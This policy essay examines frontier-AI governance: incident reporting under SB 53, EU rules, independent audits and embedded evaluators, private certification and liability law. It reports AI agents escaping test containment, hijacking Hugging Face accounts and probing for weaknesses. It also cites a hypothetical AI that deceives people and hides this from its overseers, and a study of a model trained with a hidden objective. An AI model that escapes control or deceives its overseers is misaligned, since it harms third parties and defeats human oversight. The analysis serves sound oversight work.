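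This is vertical misalignment in a law written partly to warn officials about loss of control. Three of the four definitions apply only after someone has been harmed. Medical device rules are better in this respect, because a manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it didn't have to report the escape.

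In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt. More importantly, the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like that attack.

### How much do companies disclose?

The public can't yet judge SB 53 by the number of incident reports. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized annual summary isn't due until 2027.

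The best evidence comes from an investigation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of giving people a false picture of how carefully it worked. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. If those figures are right, the public learned of roughly a third of the incidents at most. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside the investigation can tell.

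OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) also includes incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta. A shared problem is a good argument for making all the labs report. Each company mostly sees its own accidents, but an office that received reports from all of them could notice if the same kind of test environment kept failing.

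The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure published by academic researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the questions got harder and new companies were included. The 2025 scores predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law is working. Disclosure was mostly voluntary at the time, and companies' openness varied widely, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI 14.

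Publicity has had some effect on politics. Legislators introduced 21 AI measures on the first day of their new session in December. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The attorney general's lawsuit relies partly on comparing OpenAI's public promises with its conduct, though the suit itself rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

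### Would mandatory reporting have prevented the attack?

OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Reporting this activity then might have prevented the attack, but only if several things had gone right.

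For a report to have helped, OpenAI would have had to notice the probing. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline doesn't begin if the developer doesn't know about the incident. The law would also have had to cover attempted break-ins that hurt nobody. And someone would have had to act on the report, by warning Hugging Face or pressing OpenAI to stop the tests until it had fixed its containment. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports, but doesn't give it the power to halt a test.

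If OpenAI had discovered the probing in May and reported it 15 days later, Hugging Face could still have had several weeks to protect its accounts. New York's 72-hour deadline would have given it less than two more weeks. The deadline therefore matters less here than how an incident is defined and how well the developer monitors for one. Neither deadline would have helped much once the July attack had begun, because the attack lasted two and a half days, which is shorter than both.

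Faster reports still help when other companies are exposed to the same flaw. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability, and another developer's agents might have found it the following week.

### Looking less in order to report less

A duty to report what a company finds can discourage it from looking. Suppose monitoring Heron during training costs Northfield m, and has a probability q of revealing an incident. Finding the incident early saves the company g, but reporting it costs r in bad publicity and legal trouble. The expected gain from monitoring is:

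q × (g − r) − m

Let q be 50%, g $20 million and m $5 million. Without a reporting duty, r is zero and monitoring gains Northfield $5 million. If a public report would cost it $15 million, monitoring loses $2.5 million, so Northfield does better not to monitor. If the report goes only to officials and r falls to $5 million, monitoring gains it $2.5 million.

Publicity changes companies' conduct because it hurts them, but the more it hurts, the less they want to know about their own failures. SB 53 partly resolves this conflict by keeping incident reports confidential while making safety frameworks public. Aviation goes further. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar protection for AI developers should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a company could escape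 the consequences of gross carelessness by reporting it.

The law could also require companies to monitor for serious incidents. OpenAI asked for this in August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring while models are being trained or evaluated, along with stronger cybersecurity. The proposal would have addressed the July attack more directly than a shorter deadline. It would also be expensive, and one expert told Fortune it could hinder OpenAI's competitors.

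SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking the framework it wrote, so a company that promises to "take appropriate measures" is legally safer than one that promises to run a named test every month. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity may discourage this, but only if someone compares the versions.

### What nobody can disclose or check

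A law can't make developers disclose information that doesn't exist. Guha and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that would identify text as written by AI. A law could require them, but experts dispute whether anyone can reliably watermark text. A developer can publish how often testers got past Heron's safeguards, but it can't know how often attackers will, especially once the weights are public. If a law requires that figure anyway, developers will report guesses that look like measurements.

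Officials also have to check what developers do know. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception is sensible because an honest company can misjudge a new model, but someone must then find out what the company knew. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, for example, came partly from evidence the company had left out of its public report.

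*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The paper argues that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The events of 2026 support this view, because investigators learned far more by questioning OpenAI than the public had learned from the company's disclosures.

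### When publication helps attackers

Disclosure can also reduce the safety it is meant to improve. If Northfield published the exact prompts that made Heron design a pathogen, or described an unpatched flaw Heron had found in hospital software, attackers could use the report as instructions. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

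This is a reasonable compromise for dangerous technical details, but "trade secrets" could cover a lot of merely embarrassing information. It would be better to give officials and the owners of vulnerable systems the details at once, the public a prompt description of what happened, and researchers the technical account once the flaw is fixed. California can already pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a report is useless if it reaches nobody with relevant expertise.

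### Adverse event reporting as a first step

An adverse event is a harmful or dangerous incident involving a product, such as a patient's bad reaction to a drug. Guha and colleagues favor a system for reporting such events as a first step in regulating AI, because it avoids several of the problems they find in other rules. A developer can describe what happened without proving that its model is safe, and officials don't have to agree beforehand on how to test for every danger. The government also learns which harms actually occur, so it can aim any later standard or license at them. And a company with no incidents has little to report, so the rule puts little burden on small developers.

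Their article opens with a warning against acting too early. In 2010, scientists announced a cell controlled by synthetic DNA, and people feared that amateurs would soon make weapons at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Strict controls adopted then could have burdened harmless hobbyists for years. A reporting system would have shown officials how few incidents there were.

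The same reasoning supports stronger action once incidents occur. A reporting system exists to collect evidence like the more than 80 losses of control at one company, but California learned of them through an investigation after a major attack. A good system would have given officials much of that evidence earlier.

The obvious weakness is that some disasters may come without warning. Officials can learn about large accidents from small ones only if the two have similar causes. That seems likely for escapes from test environments, which range from harmless to serious, but less certain for pandemics, where the first successful misuse could be the catastrophe. Even there, developers sometimes see attempts. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. Reports of failed attempts could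 show officials what attackers are asking for, at least when the model runs on a company's own servers.

Reporting is therefore a sensible first step even for people who want licensing, provided it covers near misses and the state can act on what it learns. California's government now wants more than information. In November it recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The shutdown power would let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring every developer to get permission first, but only if they learned of the danger in time.

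## What can standards and audits do?

The baseline standards and independent testing that California has called for would address two weaknesses of its disclosure law, SB 53. Under the law, each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow, and officials take much of what the developer reports on trust. A common standard would stop developers from setting themselves easy rules, and an audit would check whether they followed the rules they had.

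### From principles to rules

A principle such as "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low" leaves Northfield to work out how to comply. A rule such as "run this virology test before release, and hold the model back if it scores above 60%" is easier to check, but Heron could pass and still be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure. Many requirements fall in between. For example, a law could make Northfield decide before training which test results would stop a release, without specifying those results.

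Schuett and colleagues base their advice to start mostly with principles on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
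7. Frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. Most of the assumptions still look right in 2026. But regulators' lack of expertise is also a problem for principles, because someone has to be able to tell Northfield that a risk it calls acceptable isn't. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build expertise urgently and third parties to help with supervision. The US testing center has instead lost its director and stopped publishing its research. Without a capable supervisor, a principle is close to a voluntary promise, and a few crude rules might protect the public better.

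Some requirements should also be more detailed than others. Officials can already set a deadline for incident reports, or require two people to approve any copying of Heron's weights, because other industries have long used similar rules. They can't sensibly set a maximum probability that Heron will escape control, because nobody knows how to measure that probability.

Auditors can help turn principles into rules. Suppose the law requires "adequate" monitoring of models used inside the company, and an auditor finds that one developer's monitoring catches most simulated attacks while another's misses half. The regulator could then require everyone to match the better result. Each company sees mainly its own results, so this comparison needs an outsider with access to several companies. METR had this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google,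 Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU has gone furthest in applying this approach to frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer whose model is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that seems just as dangerous.

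These duties are mostly principles, since the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants and finished it in July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

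Under the safety chapter, a developer must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model against them and sends the results to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, so this isn't a license. Because developers set their own criteria, two with equally dangerous models could set different limits and reach opposite decisions about release. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the looser limit was good enough.

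Other parts of the Code are already rules. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The five-day rule would arguably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell outside its own reporting threshold.

For other kinds of AI, the EU planned to rely on detailed technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring software and similar systems by up to 16 months, to December 2027, largely because companies had no standards to follow. The duties for general-purpose models didn't have to wait for a standard,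 because companies could follow the Code until one existed. This is some evidence for Schuett and colleagues' view, though the Code was easier to finish partly because it left the hardest decisions to developers.

The Act gave developers a year to adjust before the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly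 it will use them. But because it can order a model withdrawn, the EU can act against a dangerous release without making every developer ask permission first.

The Code generally also requires outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and the best experiment on auditing suggests that this is a serious flaw.

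### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the customer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

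The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years and randomly put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

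Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported numbers just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants with the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives and not from the researchers picking more honest people.

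Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had good reason to clean up because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

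A simple condition shows why the repeat checks matter. Suppose an auditor gains b from a false report, the chance of a repeat check is p, the check has a probability d of exposing a false report, and exposure costs the auditor L. Honesty pays if:

p × d × L > b

If p is 20%, b is $200,000 and a repeat check always exposes a false report, L must exceed $1 million. If the check exposes only half of false reports, L must exceed $2 million. Engineers can remeasure the smoke from a chimney fairly reliably, but a second opinion on whether Heron might deceive its developer is much less reliable. Repeat checks of AI audits would therefore have to be more frequent, or the penalties higher, to have the same effect.

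### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6.

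The city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software. The measure can also miss disparities in who gets an interview. For software that gives each applicant a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could reject nearly every woman even if half of them scored above the median.

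Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or using no such software.

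The city relied mostly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and the city received only two in the first two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

Reforms like Gujarat's would have fixed only part of this. An auditor picked and paid by the city might report more honestly, but that wouldn't help much if the auditor measured the wrong thing or the employer never ordered an audit. Officials can identify the handful of large frontier AI developers much more easily than every employer that screens résumés with software. But the measurement problem is worse for frontier AI, because its risks are harder to count than selection rates in hiring.

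### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers can let auditors in without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access. Six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms that allowed a veto.

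In September, Sam Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It also sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can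 say what access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the benefit of having evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. A report limited to released models would not tell the public about the period when that attack happened.

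Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but it could also keep an employee's warning out of the report. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

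OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, who might want to stop relying on it immediately. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish it even if the company hasn't fixed it. A similar limit would stop AI developers from delaying publication indefinitely.

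### What the public learned from METR

Inside access has already produced information that the public didn't have. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. But the company added there that it might plausibly have passed that figure, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's warning threshold was a doubling, so anyone who relied on the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its own evidence suggested.

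Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR later made its own estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spending eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducting about 15 interviews. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

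Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of its reasoning. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing the full assessment might have sped up the race that it was supposed to help people understand. A better solution would be to give the full version to a government body that must keep it secret, as tax inspectors must with companies' accounts.

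### How do these arrangements compare with Gujarat's?

| | Gujarat under the new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Who pays? | A common pool | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Not OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and office space |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for a random sample | No repeat checks announced | No repeat checks announced |
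| Who outside management gets the full findings? | The regulator | No regulator | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The payment terms are much better than those of Gujarat's old system, because METR and Transluce can't lose a fee for writing a critical report. But they could lose access, which may be worth more to them than money. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason not to upset OpenAI. METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can resist this pressure, at least while other companies also want its services.

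Goodfire is a weaker case. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps a developer fix its models shouldn't also certify them.

Choosing evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because so few organizations have the skills. A public body could still assign them to developers and change the assignments every year or two. It could pay the evaluators from a levy on developers, so that audits wouldn't depend on charities working unpaid.

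Repeat checks would be harder to design for AI models, since a model gives no single reading to compare. One method is to plant a flaw and see whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. An agency could run similar tests to check its auditors' skill, and the study's result is a strong argument for giving auditors deep access.

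Even perfect auditors would achieve little if nobody acted on their reports. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. When METR doubts Anthropic's safeguards, the company may improve them out of embarrassment, but no American official has to respond.

### Private certifiers

Ball proposes to combine standards and audits without one central regulator. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer regularly and certify that it took more care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would get a safe harbor from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The safe harbor would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or claims under civil rights and consumer protection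 laws.

The certificate would apply to the company and all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to approving models one at a time because developers update them almost weekly. He also notes that many legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability late in training. The private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

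Ball wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows which approach works best. They would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and a developer could leave one whose requirements were expensive but useless. The same freedom would let a developer escape requirements that were expensive but necessary. Gujarat's auditors competed for customers this way, and most of the plants that broke the particulate limit got a clean report. An AI certifier might be even more vulnerable, because there are only five or six frontier developers to certify and losing one could put it out of business.

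Ball replies that the government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke the license of one that ignored violations. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since they could lose their protection if its license were revoked. This would help only if officials noticed the leniency before a disaster. They would need some of the expertise that Ball doubts governments have, although checking a sample of a certifier's work is much easier than reviewing every model.

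The Gujarat experiment suggests a better design, in which the developer chooses which certifier's standards to follow and the government chooses and pays the auditor who checks compliance. This would preserve competition between standards and remove the auditor's motive to please the developer. Developers would still be tempted to pick the easiest standards, so the government would have to set a minimum. Like a licensing agency, it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it could do so once for the whole industry and leave daily supervision to others.

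Joining would remain voluntary, so the developers that most needed supervision might stay out. The number that joined would depend on how much developers feared the lawsuits that a certificate would protect them from.

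## Could liability replace permission in advance?

Private certification like Ball's relies on developers' fear of lawsuits. If that fear were strong enough, the government might not need to certify or license developers. A company that expected to pay for all the harm its models caused would have its own reasons to test them, guard them against theft and hold back the dangerous ones.

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better:

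1. whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
2. whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
3. whether it might escape a lawsuit
4. how much each system costs to run

### Knowledge and cost

Liability works well when the person who causes the harm knew more about the risk than any agency could have, as when a tree's owner cuts it down and it lands on the neighbor's garage. Developers likewise know their own models better than officials do, which favors liability. A regulator that can't tell which companies are safer has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. A licensing agency avoids some of this problem by reviewing each model, but it then depends on the developer's evidence.

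Liability only pushes a company to guard against dangers it knows about. Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that regulation can do better than liability when companies seriously underestimate a danger that officials understand. Officials may know more than companies about foreign hackers, for example, or about accidents at several labs, but there are many AI dangers that neither knows much about.

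Courts have a cost advantage over an agency because they act only after somebody is hurt, whereas an agency must also review safe models. That advantage matters less for frontier AI, which has few developers and very large possible harms. The federal testing center may eventually need about $100 million a year, which would be worth spending if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

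### When the company can't pay

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. Society would gain more than the precaution costs, so the developer ought to take it.

But if the developer is worth $10 billion, that is the most it can lose. Halving the risk saves it only $5 million a year, so it declines. Shavell's model describes this choice with two formulas. Society wants the developer to choose the spending on care, x, that minimizes

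x + p(x) × h

while the developer minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm, q is the chance that victims sue successfully, and y is what the company is worth. The two agree only if a successful lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

| Company's worth | Yearly saving if a successful lawsuit is certain | Yearly saving if its chance is 30% |
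|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $6 million |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | $15 million |

A company worth $1 trillion would therefore take the $20 million precaution if it were sure of losing in court, but not if its chance of losing were below 40%. It could also move its AI work into a subsidiary with much less to lose.

Even a company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay for the largest harms. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a loss that size would be worth $8 billion a year to society, but only $500 million to the company, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

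### When nobody can sue

If a disaster killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, no court would make even a wealthy developer pay. Its executives would still want to survive, but liability adds nothing to that motive.

Some lesser harms have no suitable plaintiff either. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI that spreads political disinformation. In another of its examples, a company publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and their progress pushes OpenAI to hurry and release something harmful. No court would plausibly hold the first company liable. Victims abroad may also struggle to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability systems tied to one country's territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, whose harms cross borders.

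Victims who can sue may still struggle to prove causation. In the 2026 laboratory trial, models made novices an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at the tasks, though they may have had no effect. If models helped attackers by the same amount, 10 of every 14 attackers who succeeded with a model would have succeeded without it. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The probability that the model was necessary for an attack's success would be 4 in 14, or 29%, so the developer would pay nothing. On statistics alone, victims could win only if the model more than doubled the attackers' chance of success.

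A court could instead make the developer pay 29% of the damages. Some American courts have divided damages similarly when patients couldn't tell which company had made the drug that injured them. Records of an attacker's conversations would also help, but the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't have any.

### What must a victim prove?

Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It can cover harm from a stolen model, published weights or a model that a company uses only internally.

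The victim normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main proposal, not building the model doesn't count as one. Voluntary standards can help a court decide what was reasonable, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that NIST's framework for managing AI risk may already do this. Congress could also write a duty of care into a statute, as a Senate draft would. But as long as nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, a developer could take every known precaution, cause a disaster anyway and owe nothing.

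Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its AI causes, even if the developer was careful. American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants something similar for frontier AI. This would give developers a reason to invent new precautions, because taking the established ones would not excuse them. Courts also wouldn't have to decide how careful a developer should have been.

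Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could keep useful models off the market, because developers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose releasing Heron would save hospitals $1 billion by finding flaws in their software, earn Northfield $50 million, and lead to $200 million of harm from misuse. The public would be better off with Heron, but under strict liability Northfield would lose $150 million by releasing it. Weil answers that the government can subsidize such benefits directly. That works when officials can identify the benefits beforehand, which is difficult for a model with thousands of uses.

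Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

Product liability applies when a defective product injures someone, and parts of it are strict, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, these rules mostly cover things companies sell or distribute. A negligence claim might cover the Hugging Face attack, but a product liability claim probably wouldn't, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally.

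Negligence law seldom covers losses that are purely financial or emotional, so if a carelessly designed AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts require developers to guard against AI agents doing things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. This would make lawsuits cheaper for victims, but juries might sometimes blame a developer for a failure nobody could have prevented.

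### What have the lawsuits settled?

The leading American cases concern chatbots and their users' mental health. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot and then killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and let product liability claims proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

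OpenAI faces similar claims. The Raine family sued in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, and seven more lawsuits followed on one day in November. In December a bank sued over a man's killing of his mother, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

Character.AI and Google's settlements with the families left the legal questions undecided. A ruling that a case may proceed means only that the claims could succeed if the facts are proved. No jury in the Garcia case decided whether the company had been careless or whether the chatbot had caused the death.

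Legislatures have settled a few more questions about liability. A 2025 California law stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

These cases show that AI developers can't count on getting lawsuits thrown out early, but the cases are much less useful as a guide to catastrophic harm. Each involves a known victim, a known chatbot and often a record of what it wrote, and the developer could probably afford the damages. All of these conditions might be absent in a pandemic.

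### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also have courts award them when an accident shows that a developer had risked something far worse.

In his example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from the people in charge. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which would be split among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

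The developer could pay $2 billion but not $1 trillion. Developers who expect such awards have a reason to reduce the larger risk in advance. But $2 billion is enough only if a system this dangerous almost always causes a smaller accident first. If only one in ten such systems did, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to expect to pay $2 billion on average. At one in a hundred, it would have to be $200 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly if these smaller accidents are rare.

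The law is another obstacle. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for such awards, but considers legislation more likely. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that this change would affect all of tort law. It also questions whether awards based on loosely related accidents would make clear to developers what to fix.

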